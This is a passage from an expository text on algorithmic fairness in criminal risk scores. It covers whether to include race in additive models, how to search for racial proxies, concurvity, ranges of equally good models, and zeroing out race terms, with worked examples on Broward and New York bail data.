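Tan and colleagues argue that leaving race out makes bias harder to see and correct. They reason that racial bias in a data set is likely to be in the outcomes, which deleting the race column does not change, and that any large real-world data set contains many correlations between race and the remaining features. A model trained on biased outcomes will therefore learn some of the bias through those features, leaving no single plot for an auditor to inspect or single term for a designer to change. Tan and colleagues think leaving race out mainly benefits whoever deploys the model, who can incorrectly claim that it is unbiased because it does not use race.

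In the running example, race still contributes 0.144 to the group gap after the analyst leaves it out. If twenty features shared that amount equally, each would add about 0.007, far too little to notice on a shape plot.

The argument fails if race is uncorrelated with every other feature and every combination of features. A model without race then cannot reconstruct it from the other features, and the groups have the same average score. Tan and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for large data sets, and the Broward features are far from meeting it.

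Between these extremes, leaving race out removes part of its effect. In the running example, the contribution of race to the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.144. The size of the reduction depends on how well the other features predict race. Zeng and colleagues tried to predict whether each prisoner was white, Black or Hispanic from the features in their recidivism models. Every method did much better than chance but was far from perfect, so a model without race could have reproduced only part of any race effect in their data.

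Accuracy is little reason to include race or leave it out. When Zeng and colleagues added race to their models of new arrests, the AUC of ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. The better reason to train with race is that it makes the race effect visible. A designer can delete the race term after training, so a court doesn't have to score people by race.

Some designers might prefer to drop neighborhood too. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that this can improve predictions of offending even though it worsens predictions of arrest. Heavy policing makes an offense more likely to lead to arrest, so among people with the same number of past arrests, those from heavily policed neighborhoods have probably committed fewer offenses. If past offending predicts future offending and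 neighborhood has little effect of its own, they are also less likely to offend again. But a model that uses neighborhood to predict arrests gives them higher scores, because they are more likely to be arrested again.

One proposed rule is to leave a feature out if, among people with the same values of the other features, it is positively correlated with arrest and negatively correlated with offending, or the reverse. In simulations, including neighborhood always improved predictions of arrest, but leaving it out improved predictions of behavior when neighborhood had only a weak effect on behavior. Whether neighborhood meets the rule's condition in real data can't be determined from arrest data alone, because its correlation with offending is unknown. When the condition holds, leaving out race can make matters worse by enlarging the neighborhood coefficient, as in the running example.

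### Finding proxies when there is no race term

An auditor who knows people's race can add it to the model, retrain on the same data and compare each shape plot with the original. In the running example, the neighborhood coefficient falls from 0.74 to 0.50, which shows that 0.24 of the original coefficient was acting as a proxy for race. Tschantz traces this idea at least as far back as a 2007 US Federal Trade Commission report on credit-based car insurance scores.

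Small changes in many plots can add up, so the auditor should also sum the changes for each person and compare the group averages. In the running example, the averages differ by 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144, which is how much race contributed to the gap when it was left out of the model.

Comparing models fitted with and without race is unreliable when another feature nearly duplicates race. Tschantz describes two features identical to each other and to the outcome. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, gives each a coefficient of 0.5 when both are included and 1 when only one is. Each therefore looks like a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, which tends to set some coefficients to zero, may drop either of them. Additive models have the same problem when the other features nearly determine race.

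Zeng and colleagues predicted race from the features, which does not require retraining the risk model. This test shows whether a model could reconstruct race, but not whether the risk model does. For example, a person's taste in music might predict race well and still have no effect on the risk score.

### Searching for combinations of features

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, look for parts of a model that correlate with race and affect the model's output. A single feature may do neither strongly. Tschantz gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which is much more informative about whether they are an immigrant if one also knows the country they live in.

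For a linear score Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, Yeom and colleagues define a component as

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ,

where each α is between 0 and 1. A component can thus include all, none or a fraction of each feature's contribution. Fractions matter because half of one contribution plus all of another may track race better than any sum of whole contributions. Two numbers describe a component, with Z standing for the protected attribute:

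- Its association with Z is their squared correlation, Cov(P,Z)²/[Var(P)·Var(Z)].
- Its influence is Var(P)/Var(Ŷ). This measures how much the score would typically change if the component took its value from another randomly chosen person.

A model has (ε,δ)-proxy use if some component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. In the running example without race, the whole score is such a component, with an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1.

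A model can contain strong proxies for race even if the groups have the same average score. One feature might raise group 1's average by 0.3 while another lowers it by 0.3. The gap between the groups' averages is then zero, but each feature's contribution still tracks race. Yeom and colleagues consider looking for proxies better than measuring the gap for this reason, and they note that the US Supreme Court does not accept equal overall results as a complete defense against a claim of disparate impact.

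Trying every combination is impossible, so they turn the search into a geometry problem:

1. Represent each feature's contribution as an arrow whose squared length is its variance, and represent race as another arrow. The squared cosine of the angle between two arrows is their association.
2. Draw a cone around the race arrow, just wide enough to contain every arrow with an association of at least ε.
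3. Find the longest component inside the cone, by choosing the α's that maximize Var(P).
4. Repeat with a cone pointing the opposite way, to find components that are negatively correlated with race.

If the longest component in either cone has an influence of at least δ, the model contains a proxy. Otherwise it contains none.

Step 3 can be hard to solve exactly. A faster version replaces the length of the combined arrow with the sum of the lengths of its parts. That sum is never less than the combined length, so if the fast search finds nothing above the threshold, there is no proxy. If it finds a component above the threshold, the auditor has to compute that component's true influence, because it may be a false alarm. Each search took less than a second on the data sets that Yeom and colleagues tried.

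The method is defined for linear regression, but its algebra only requires that the score be a sum. An auditor can apply it to an additive model by replacing each βX with the corresponding term f(x).

Yeom and colleagues did not have the Chicago Police Department's formula for its Strategic Subject List, so they trained a linear model to reproduce the scores of 290,085 people from the eight stated inputs. The model explained about 80 percent of the variance in the scores.

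| Minimum association with race | Largest influence found | Upper limit from the fast search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The proxies for race were weak, and those for gender were weaker still. The whole score has an influence of 1 by definition, so its association with race must be below 0.01, which means a correlation below 0.1.

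Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race. Because it is a plausible cause of involvement in shootings, Yeom and colleagues tested what would remain if an auditor accepted its use. They excused a proxy if it stopped being one once gang membership was removed and if it was not much more closely associated with race than gang membership was. Every component they did not excuse had an association with race below 0.033.

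The result supports the department's claim that it avoided discriminatory inputs, at least for the part of the score that the linear model reproduces. But the search compares people who are already in the police data, so it can't detect bias in how they got there.

**Communities and Crime.** The second model predicts violent crime rates in communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the features that directly measure race and those with missing data, leaving 90 features. They defined the protected attribute as the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents.

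The search found a component combining 58 of the 90 features, with an association with race of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. No single feature had an association above 0.73, so an auditor checking features one at a time would have underestimated how well the model can track race. Excusing any one feature made little difference, because others could take its place.

The predicted crime rates had an association of 0.65 with race, compared with 0.48 for the recorded rates. Yeom and colleagues say that the model amplifies the bias in the data, but the increase may arise mostly because predictions vary less than recorded outcomes, which raises their correlation with race. A model that explained 74 percent of the variance in crime rates would produce the same increase even if predicted crime rose no faster with the racial measure than recorded crime does.

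Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions. This is possible because other features cancel most of it out. Such extreme values are likely when a regression gives large, opposite coefficients to nearly interchangeable features, and they are weak evidence of how the finished score treats anyone. The component with an influence of 0.34 is better evidence of a proxy, though it too comes from a search through a very large number of combinations. Tschantz warns that auditors can go "proxy fishing" when there are many ways to find a correlation. Testing whether that component also tracks race in communities the search did not use would help rule out a chance match.

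## Why equally accurate models can disagree about race

An analyst can train two additive models on the same people, find them equally accurate, and see a racial difference in one model's race plot but not in the other's. Accuracy depends only on the sum of the terms. When features are correlated, many different sets of terms add up to nearly the same sum, and the fitting method determines which set the analyst gets.

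### Concurvity

The technical name for this problem is concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as the existence of functions h for which

h_i(x_i) ≈ Σ_{j≠i} h_j(x_j),

so that a sum of functions of the other features nearly reproduces some function of feature i. For any number Δ, it follows that

Σ_d f_d(x_d) ≈ [f_i(x_i) + Δ·h_i(x_i)] + Σ_{j≠i} [f_j(x_j) − Δ·h_j(x_j)].

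Adding any multiple of h_i to one term and subtracting the matching amounts from the others therefore leaves the predictions almost unchanged.

Suppose segregation in the running example were complete, with all of group 1 living in the neighborhood and all of group 0 living outside it. Every row of this table has an intercept of 0.45 and gives the same predictions, 0.90 for group 1 and 0 for group 0.

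| Race term (group 1 / group 0) | Neighborhood term (inside / outside) |
|---|---|
| +0.20 / −0.20 | +0.25 / −0.25 |
| 0 / 0 | +0.45 / −0.45 |
| +0.45 / −0.45 | 0 / 0 |
| −0.20 / +0.20 | +0.65 / −0.65 |

All of these terms average zero, so centering does not help an analyst choose among the rows.

Features can have this problem without being linearly correlated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a normally distributed variable centered on zero and its absolute value. The two have zero correlation, but a V-shaped function of the first reproduces the second exactly. Race could be related to age in a similar way if one group were concentrated among the middle-aged.

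Real data are seldom so extreme. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a limit on the damage when the dependence is only partial. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of race can have with any function of the other features. If a numeric outcome really follows an additive model, then

mean squared error of the race term ≤ mean squared error of the predictions / (1 − ρ²),

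where the prediction error excludes noise that no model could predict. In the running example ρ is 0.6. If predictions are typically off by 0.05, the difference between the two groups' race terms can be off by at most 0.125. If 98 percent of group 1 and 2 percent of group 0 lived in the neighborhood, ρ would be 0.96 and the difference could be off by 0.36, almost as much as the race coefficient of 0.4.

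More data reduce prediction error, but they can't separate the effects of features that are perfectly dependent in the whole population. Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish this dependence from concurvity that exists only in the training sample, which a very flexible model can produce even from unrelated features. For example, if a file recorded exact dates of birth, an unrestricted age curve could have a separate value for each person and reproduce the race column perfectly. This is unlikely with the coarse features in the Broward file.

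### Different race terms on the Broward data

Chang and colleagues trained six kinds of additive model on the Broward file, and the average AUCs were nearly identical, between 0.742 and 0.745.

The race plots still differ. The ordinary EBM and a spline model show clear racial differences, as does FLAM, which penalizes every change in a curve and so produces long flat stretches. But the race plot is almost flat for the version of the EBM that Chang and colleagues call "best first", which always picks the most useful feature next. This version also shows little effect of sex, while the ordinary EBM puts women below men.

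In Chang and colleagues' plot for the ordinary EBM, the vertical axis runs from about −0.6 to 0.1 in log odds. The term is centered to average zero across defendants, so the lowest value must belong to a fairly small group. If white defendants, who make up a third of the data, were near −0.6, some other group would have to be well above the top of the axis. The most striking contrast in the plot therefore involves this smaller group, rather than being between Black and white defendants.

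Models can also disagree for reasons other than concurvity. FLAM shows no effect of length of stay in jail, while the spline curve rises steeply on an axis that reaches 10 in log odds. Chang and colleagues attribute this difference to the spline method's overconfident extrapolation into ranges with few people.

### How the order of fitting changes the race term

The ordinary EBM cycles through the features, so it adds a tree for race in every round. The best-first version adds one only when race would reduce the remaining error more than any other feature.

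Suppose the neighborhood coefficient in the running example is still 0.5 but the race coefficient is only 0.1. Each tree uses one feature and adds a hundredth of the difference in average error between that feature's two values. At the start, the difference is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.56 for neighborhood and 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40 for race, so the best-first algorithm chooses neighborhood. It keeps choosing neighborhood until the model's neighborhood coefficient reaches 0.40, when the remaining difference is 0.16 for both features. At that point, the model has captured 90 percent of the variation the two features can explain, and its race term is still exactly flat.

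An algorithm that rotates between the features reaches the same 90 percent with different terms.

| | Neighborhood coefficient | Race coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Best first, at 90 percent | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rotation, at 90 percent | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Rotation overstates the race effect because early on it attributes to race differences that are due to neighborhood. If the correct race coefficient were zero, rotation would still give about 0.12 at this stage, while best first would give zero.

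With enough training, both algorithms would reach the correct values. But the software stops training when predictions on held-out people no longer improve. If race has only a small effect, using it improves those predictions very little, so the best-first algorithm may stop before it uses race much. The result is similar to deliberately leaving race out of the model, but unintentional.

Some evidence suggests that long training removes such disagreements. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to California house prices with several unrelated methods, including neural networks and boosted trees that pick features greedily. The methods that converged produced nearly the same curves. An analyst who finds two very different race plots should therefore first check whether both models have finished training. However, Di Cecco acknowledges that correlated features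 could in principle lead equally accurate methods to different curves. Siems and colleagues found signs of this in the same housing data. When they trained a NAM from 60 random starting points, the importance of strongly correlated features varied considerably between runs.

### Measuring feature sparsity

Chang and colleagues call a model's tendency to rely on few features "feature sparsity", and they measure its opposite, feature density, as follows:

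1. Take a trained model and keep only the intercept. Count its error as 100 and the full model's error as 0.
2. Put back the term that reduces the error most, and record the new error.
3. Repeat until every term is back.
4. Compute the area under the curve of error against number of terms, as a percentage of the whole.

The density is close to 0 if one term accounts for nearly all of the drop in error, so that the error falls at once, and 50 if all terms contribute equally, so that the error falls in a straight line.

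| Method | Density, Broward data | Average density, ten data sets | Race plot on Broward data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, rotation | 18.3 | 20.4 | Clear differences |
| Splines | 17.3 | 19.3 | Clear differences |
| FLAM | 17.2 | 17.2 | Clear differences |
| EBM, best first | 17.0 | 16.2 | Almost flat |

The density measure separates the two EBMs as expected on average, but it is a poor guide to the race plot. FLAM and the best-first EBM have almost the same density on the Broward data, but their race plots differ. Race adds so little accuracy there that its term hardly affects the area under the curve, so an auditor has to look at the race term directly.

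### Losses by group

Chang and colleagues also argue that sparse models predict worse for small groups. They compared the models by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A lower loss means better predictions. They also retrained the ordinary EBM without race.

| Group | People | EBM | EBM, best first | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
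| Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 (+0.5%) | 0.587 (+0.1%) |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 (+0.7%) | 0.591 (+0.1%) |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 (0.0%) | 0.590 (0.0%) |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 (+1.5%) | 0.544 (+0.3%) |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 (+6.5%) | 0.498 (+6.1%) |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 (−2.3%) | 0.579 (+1.4%) |

The most prominent figure in this comparison, the 6 percent loss for Asian defendants, is based on 31 people. A test set with 15 percent of the data would include about five of them and one or two Native Americans.

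The figure is fragile, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that including race lowers the predicted probability for every Asian defendant from 33 to 25 percent. This reduces the loss by 0.11 for each person without a recorded outcome and increases it by 0.28 for each person with one. Three more recorded outcomes among the 31 people would erase the advantage of including race.

The results for Native Americans look like noise, since the group has only 11 people. Their loss fell by 5.3 percent when Chang and colleagues retrained the EBM without sex as a feature, a larger change than either model in the table produced. They suggest that this explains why the best-first model, which makes little use of sex, did better for this group, but chance is an equally good explanation.

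Better evidence comes from US census data that Chang and colleagues used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The best-first model's loss was 5.3 percent higher overall, so this is not a comparison of equally accurate models. Its loss was 5.2 percent higher for white people, 7.1 percent higher for the 311 American Indians and Eskimos in the data, and 19.1 percent higher for the 271 people classified as "other". Retraining the ordinary EBM without race raised its loss by only 0.15 percent overall, but by 5.6 percent for American Indians and Eskimos and 1.0 percent for "other".

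Together, the results make it plausible that leaving out race harms predictions for some small groups. On the Broward data, the effect on Black defendants is tiny, and the effect on the smallest groups is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

### Whether spreading effects helps to find bias

Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects over many features, such as the ordinary EBM, because these are more likely to alert people to possible bias, which they can then investigate. They admit that there is "no easy way to judge" which model is more "causally" correct.

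The recommendation makes sense for screening. A flat race plot from a best-first model may only mean that the model attributed the race effect to age, prior offenses and other features, and an auditor who trusted the plot would stop looking for bias. If the ordinary EBM exaggerates the effect, the auditor spends some extra time on further checks.

It doesn't follow that the ordinary EBM's race term is closer to the truth. Another experiment by Chang and colleagues bears on this. They trained five kinds of additive model on real data, used each one to generate new outcomes, and tested how well other models recovered the known curves. They scored each method from 0 (worst) to 100 (best) and kept its lowest score across the five generators. Averaged over six data sets, the results were:

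| Method | Recovery of known curves |
|---|---|
| FLAM | 53.8 |
| XGBoost restricted to single-feature trees | 52.2 |
| EBM, rotation | 38.1 |
| Splines | 35.1 |
| EBM, best first | 22.8 |

The ordinary EBM beat its best-first version. But FLAM, one of the sparser methods, did best, and XGBoost, which also picks features greedily, came close behind. So a method that spreads an effect across many features doesn't necessarily estimate it more accurately. None of the six data sets concerned crime, and the scores cover all features together, so they don't show which method recovers a race term best.

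A clear race term in an ordinary EBM is a reason to investigate. But to claim that the data require a racial difference, an analyst would have to show that every equally accurate model includes one.

### Penalizing correlated terms

Siems and colleagues try to prevent concurvity during training. They add a penalty, λ·R, to the prediction error, where R is the average of

|Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|

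over all pairs of terms, and λ sets its strength. They apply it to NAMs, since it requires a model that software can train by gradual adjustment of all terms at once.

On the California housing data, the penalty reduced R from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the typical prediction error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. The importance of each feature also varied less between runs with different random starting points. For strongly correlated pairs, such as longitude and latitude, the results fell into two clusters because the penalty pushed the model toward using only one feature of the pair.

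With two identical features, the unpenalized model used both and the penalized model used one or the other, depending on the starting point. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the penalized model used that one more often.

Zhang and colleagues object that the choice between redundant features is arbitrary, so a stable model does not give full insight into the data. In an artificial example with seven features, they trained NAMs on two sets of three. One set contained the three features that determine the outcome, and the other replaced one of these with a feature that predicts the outcome but does not determine it. The typical errors were 0.528 and 0.539, with standard deviations of about 0.01, so accuracy alone would be a weak reason to prefer the correct set.

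For race, this choice can decide the audit's result. In the running example with a race coefficient of 0.4, any non-flat race and neighborhood terms have a correlation of 0.6, however small the terms are. A strong penalty therefore forces one of them to be flat. Flattening race raises the mean squared error by 0.4² × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.0256, and flattening neighborhood raises it by 0.5² × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.04. The better solution therefore has a flat race plot and a neighborhood coefficient of 0.74, the same model that results from leaving race out. If the race coefficient were 0.6, the better solution would have a flat neighborhood plot, and race would account for the entire group gap of 0.90. A modest change in the data can thus change the race plot from showing no effect to showing one that is too large.

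Pfeuffer and colleagues explain more generally that making a feature's term uncorrelated with race removes the part of its effect that race can predict, which is exactly its contribution to the group gap. The penalized model no longer measures how much race matters among people who are alike on the other features, which was the original question.

A low R also doesn't guarantee that race is unrelated to the other features. Suppose 20 features are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.2 with race. Together they explain 20 × 0.2², or 80 percent, of the variance in race. Yet if all the terms are straight lines, R is only 20 × 0.2 / 210, or about 0.02, because most of the 210 pairs don't involve race.

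Siems and colleagues did not test the penalty on crime data, and they leave its effect on fairness to future work.

### The range of race terms among good models

Another option is to consider every model that predicts nearly as well as the best one and report the range of their race terms. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Zhang and colleagues think showing experts several such models is currently the best compromise.

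For additive models fitted by least squares, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give an exact formula. If t is the amount by which a model's mean squared error may exceed the minimum, any quantity that is a weighted sum of the coefficients, such as the difference between two groups' race terms, ranges over

best estimate ± √t × √(aᵀA⁻¹a).

Here a is the vector of weights in that sum, and A is a matrix of the average products of the model's inputs. For the race coefficient in the running example, the second square root is 1/√[Var(R) × (1 − ρ²)], where R is membership in group 1.

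| Correlation of neighborhood and race | Range of race coefficients for t = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| 0.96 | −0.31 to 1.11 |

Laberge and colleagues would report only what all good models agree on. Under that rule, an analyst could say that belonging to group 1 raises the score when the correlation is 0.60, but could not say whether it raises or lowers the score when the correlation is 0.96.

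They tested the approach on house prices and first discarded one feature from each strongly correlated pair, because they expected such pairs to increase disagreement. Doing the same in an audit of racial bias would be risky. Dropping features correlated with race would narrow the range, but the race term would then compare people who are alike on fewer features.

For yes-or-no outcomes, no exact formula describes the set of good models. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate the set with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. With an ellipsoid, it is quick to find a feature's highest and lowest importance or to draw thousands of good models at random. They define importance as the feature's average absolute contribution, so a minimum near zero means some good model hardly uses the feature.

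They applied the method to a version of the COMPAS data with 6,907 people and seven features, and found that prior offenses had a slightly higher minimum importance than age. For race, an auditor would do better to compute the range of the difference in scores between groups, because importance does not show which group has the higher score.

The range depends heavily on how much extra loss the analyst allows. Zhong and colleagues mostly allow 1 percent above the minimum. Chang and colleagues' EBM without race had a loss only 0.1 percent higher, so it easily counts as a good model by roughly that standard, and the range of race terms on the Broward data would include zero.

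But 1 percent is a loose tolerance for a file of this size. Changing the difference between Black defendants and everyone else by g raises the loss by roughly ½ × 0.2 × g²/4, where 0.2 is about the average of p(1 − p). An increase of 1 percent of the 0.586 loss therefore lets the difference move by about 0.48 log odds in either direction, even if race were unrelated to every other feature. A 95 percent confidence interval would extend only about 0.11 in either direction. An analyst who reports a range should therefore give it for several tolerances, including one that corresponds to sampling error.

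The terms for small groups have especially wide ranges, because even a large change in one barely affects the total loss. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 good models of hospital mortality and examined a sudden drop in one curve. The drop appeared in 7,012 of the models, and in some of the others the curve jumped upward at the same place. That stretch of the curve contained only about 0.01 percent of the data, or roughly three patients. The race term for the 11 Native Americans in the Broward file would probably vary widely too.

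More recent work computes such collections faster for simpler models. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a pool of 1,000 near-optimal logistic regressions, each limited to ten features, fitted to artificial data with strongly correlated features. In some of these models, one feature took the place of another and had almost the same importance. If race were one of such a pair, only some of the near-optimal models would use it. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for visualizing such collections, says that additive models can be enumerated completely. However, Zhong and colleagues' ellipsoid is an approximation and contains infinitely many models.

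These methods could also help a developer hide a racial difference. Zhong and colleagues' method lets users request a particular curve, then finds the good model that comes closest to it. A developer could request a flat race plot, lose almost no accuracy, and publish only that model. An auditor with access to the training data could detect this by computing the full range of race terms among the good models.

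## Removing or editing the race term after training

When a race plot shows a difference between groups, the simplest correction is zeroing out, which sets the trained race term to zero for everyone without retraining. The invented 22-year-old with no prior offenses had a race term of +0.10, which brought the predicted probability to 50.5 percent. Zeroing out lowers that probability to 48.0 percent. A defendant with the same record and a race term of −0.10 would go from 45.5 to 48.0 percent.

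Agarwal and colleagues recommend zeroing out the race term in their Broward model. Like Tan and colleagues, they would rather train with race and then remove its effect than leave race out beforehand. They expect the edit to lower the AUC, because race helps predict the recorded outcome, but think the edited model may be fairer for bail decisions.

Since every term averages zero over the training data, removing one leaves the average score unchanged. In a yes-or-no model the score is in log odds, so the average probability can still change. Suppose two equally large racial groups have log odds of −1 and −3, or probabilities of 26.9 and 4.7 percent. The average probability is 15.8 percent, but removing the race term gives everyone log odds of −2, or a probability of 11.9 percent. The analyst can raise the intercept to correct this. With a race term of ±0.10, the change in average probability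 is negligible.

### Averaging over race

Economists had worked out the same correction for ordinary regression. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, wanted to keep contentious features such as zip codes without letting them stand in for race, and tried their method on data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, describe how it works:

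1. Fit the model with every feature, including race.
2. To make a prediction, use the person's own values for all the other features.
3. In place of the person's race, use the population average.

In the running example, half of all people belong to group 1 and the race coefficient is 0.4, so averaging over race adds 0.20 to everyone's score. When the race term is centered, the intercept already includes this constant, so averaging over race and zeroing out the race term are equivalent for an additive score.

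| | Full model | Trained without race | Race term zeroed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, outside the neighborhood | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Group 0, in the neighborhood | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Group 1, outside the neighborhood | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Group 1, in the neighborhood | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Group gap | 0.70 | 0.444 | 0.30 |

Both corrected models give the same score to people who differ only in race. The gap is smaller after zeroing out the race term because the neighborhood coefficient stays at 0.50, whereas training without race raises it to 0.74.

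Zeroing out the race term does not always shrink the gap. In the earlier variant with a neighborhood coefficient of −0.5, group 1 scores 0.10 higher than the other group in the full model, but 0.30 lower without the race term.

### Whether the remaining gap is legitimate

The remaining 0.30 is the part of the original gap due to the neighborhood. Living there predicts the outcome even among people of the same race, and a larger share of group 1 lives there.

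Yang and Dobbie consider such a difference acceptable. They count a disparity as unwarranted only if it comes from race itself or from another feature standing in for race, and the method removes both. Demographic parity does require equal predictions by race, at least on average for each group, although Yang and Dobbie say they know of no definition of algorithmic fairness that does. Johndrow and Lum argue for making predictions independent of race, which would also rule out the 0.30.

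People reject the remaining gap for two reasons. Some object that segregation put group 1 in the neighborhood and that a court should not add to the harm. This is a moral disagreement that more data would not settle. Others doubt the coefficient of 0.5, because if police patrol the neighborhood heavily, residents of both groups get arrested more often for the same behavior. If half of the 0.5 reflects patrols, policing accounts for 0.15 of the remaining gap, and zeroing out the race term would not remove that 0.15.

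Yang and Dobbie are sympathetic to the second objection when critics raise it about criminal records, but they know of no systematic way to correct for the problem. They also know of no government that interprets a prior conviction differently depending on the defendant's race. They recommend looking for inputs that measure behavior better.

### What has to be true for zeroing out to work

Zeroing out removes only the part of the race effect that training put into the race term. Under complete segregation, the four models in the earlier table gave identical predictions but divided the effect differently between race and neighborhood. After an analyst zeroes out the race term, the gaps are:

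| Race term before the edit (group 1 / group 0) | Group gap before | Group gap after |
|---|---|---|
| +0.20 / −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| +0.45 / −0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| −0.20 / +0.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The analyst could not tell from the predictions which of these results to expect. If the race term is already flat, the edit does nothing. Chang and colleagues' best-first EBM predicts about as well as the ordinary EBM, but its race plot on the Broward data is almost flat, so the edit would hardly change it. A developer could truthfully say that such a model's race term had been set to zero, even though every defendant's score stayed practically the same.

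Yang and Dobbie discuss a similar objection from the legal scholar Talia Gillis. In Gillis's simulations, lasso regression selected race in some training samples but not others, and its weight varied when selected, so the correction depended on which sample was drawn. Yang and Dobbie reply that a designer can strip racial information from the other features before training, so that the correction no longer depends on whether the algorithm selects race. They concede that applying their approach to machine learning needs more work.

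If the model has a pairwise term that includes race, zeroing out the race term may not remove all of race's effect. In the earlier example, where race has opposite effects on younger and older defendants, an EBM could put the whole effect in a pairwise term for race and age. The race plot would then be flat, and zeroing out the race term would leave the racial difference in each age group unchanged.

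The analyst could forbid pairs containing race before training, but other features might then absorb some of the effect, as they do when race is missing. It is better to train with the race-age pair, then average it over race at each age and add the result to the age term. Agarwal and colleagues' model with separate curves for men and women has two race terms, and an analyst would have to zero out both.

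Whether the edit makes scores fairer also depends on why the groups' recorded outcomes differ. In the invented arrest data, a race term of 0.44 could come entirely from unequal recording or entirely from a real difference in offending. Setting it to zero corrects the groups' relative scores if the cause is unequal recording, but hides a real difference if the cause is offending. If differences in offending and recording cancel out, the race term is already zero, so the edit changes nothing and the model still overstates group 1's relative risk.

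### Accuracy and calibration

Zeroing out usually reduces accuracy more than retraining without race does. Retraining finds the model that best fits the training data using the other features, and the zeroed-out model is only one of the models it could choose. In the running example, retraining without race raises the mean squared error by 0.0256, while zeroing out raises it by 0.4² × 0.25 = 0.04. The full model's scores have a variance of 0.1625, so zeroing out loses about a quarter of the variance the full model explains.

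Removing the race term would probably raise the loss on the Broward data only slightly. If the term separates Black defendants from everyone else by 0.20, the approximation used earlier for the range of good models gives an increase of about ½ × 0.2 × 0.2²/4 = 0.001, or less than 0.2 percent of the EBM's loss of 0.586. This average can hide larger increases for small groups, some of which already had higher losses when Chang and colleagues retrained without race.

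The edit harms calibration within groups more visibly. In the running example, group 1's average recorded outcome is 0.80 but its average score after the edit is 0.60, while group 0's averages are 0.10 and 0.30. Among people with the same edited score, members of group 1 have recorded outcomes 0.40 higher on average. People who trust the recorded outcomes will see this gap as a serious fault, but those who think it reflects biased arrests will see it as the purpose of the edit.

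When the two groups are pooled, the edited scores also don't match the average recorded outcomes. People in the neighborhood get 0.70 although their outcomes average 0.82, and people outside it get 0.20 although theirs average 0.08. Developers often recalibrate a finished model by adjusting its scores to match the recorded outcomes. Here, that would change 0.70 to 0.82 and 0.20 to 0.08, undoing the edit and giving exactly the model trained without race, with its gap of 0.444. With many features, recalibration would undo the edit only partly.

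The two corrections may also lead to the same decisions. A court that releases the lowest-scoring half of defendants uses only the ranking, and both corrected models rank people outside the neighborhood below people inside it. With several features, the rankings can differ, but only to the extent that leaving out race changes the features' relative weights.

### A test on New York bail cases

Yang and Dobbie compared these corrections on pretrial data from New York City. They started with all 1,460,462 arraignments between November 2008 and November 2013 and kept the 379,048 cases in which a Black or white non-Hispanic man was charged with a felony or misdemeanor and the case did not end at arraignment. Only released defendants can miss a court date, so the analysis covers the 264,379 cases in which the defendant was released. Black defendants account for 76 percent of those cases.

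The outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York judges could lawfully consider when setting bail. Black defendants failed to appear in 16 percent of their cases, and white defendants in 10 percent. Failure to appear probably depends less on policing than a new arrest does, but the records of past convictions used to predict it are still affected by policing.

Yang and Dobbie fitted linear models with 11 features similar to those in the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial score that does not use race. The features covered age, current charges, prior convictions, past failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest. All were correlated with race. With race in the model, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date than otherwise similar white defendants.

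Removing race from training changed the other coefficients only slightly. Being ten years older now lowered predicted risk by 2.8 percentage points instead of 2.6, and a drunk-driving charge lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4.

Another correction tested was fitting the model to white defendants only and applying it to everyone. The idea is that white defendants' records may be less distorted by discriminatory policing. A simulation then ranked defendants by each model's predictions and released those with the lowest predicted risk.

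| Model | Black share of those released, at release rates of 50 / 70 / 90% | Failures to appear among those released, at 50 / 70 / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6 / 69.0 / 73.8% | 8.35 / 10.13 / 12.58% |
| Trained without race | 69.5 / 71.8 / 74.3% | 8.38 / 10.20 / 12.61% |
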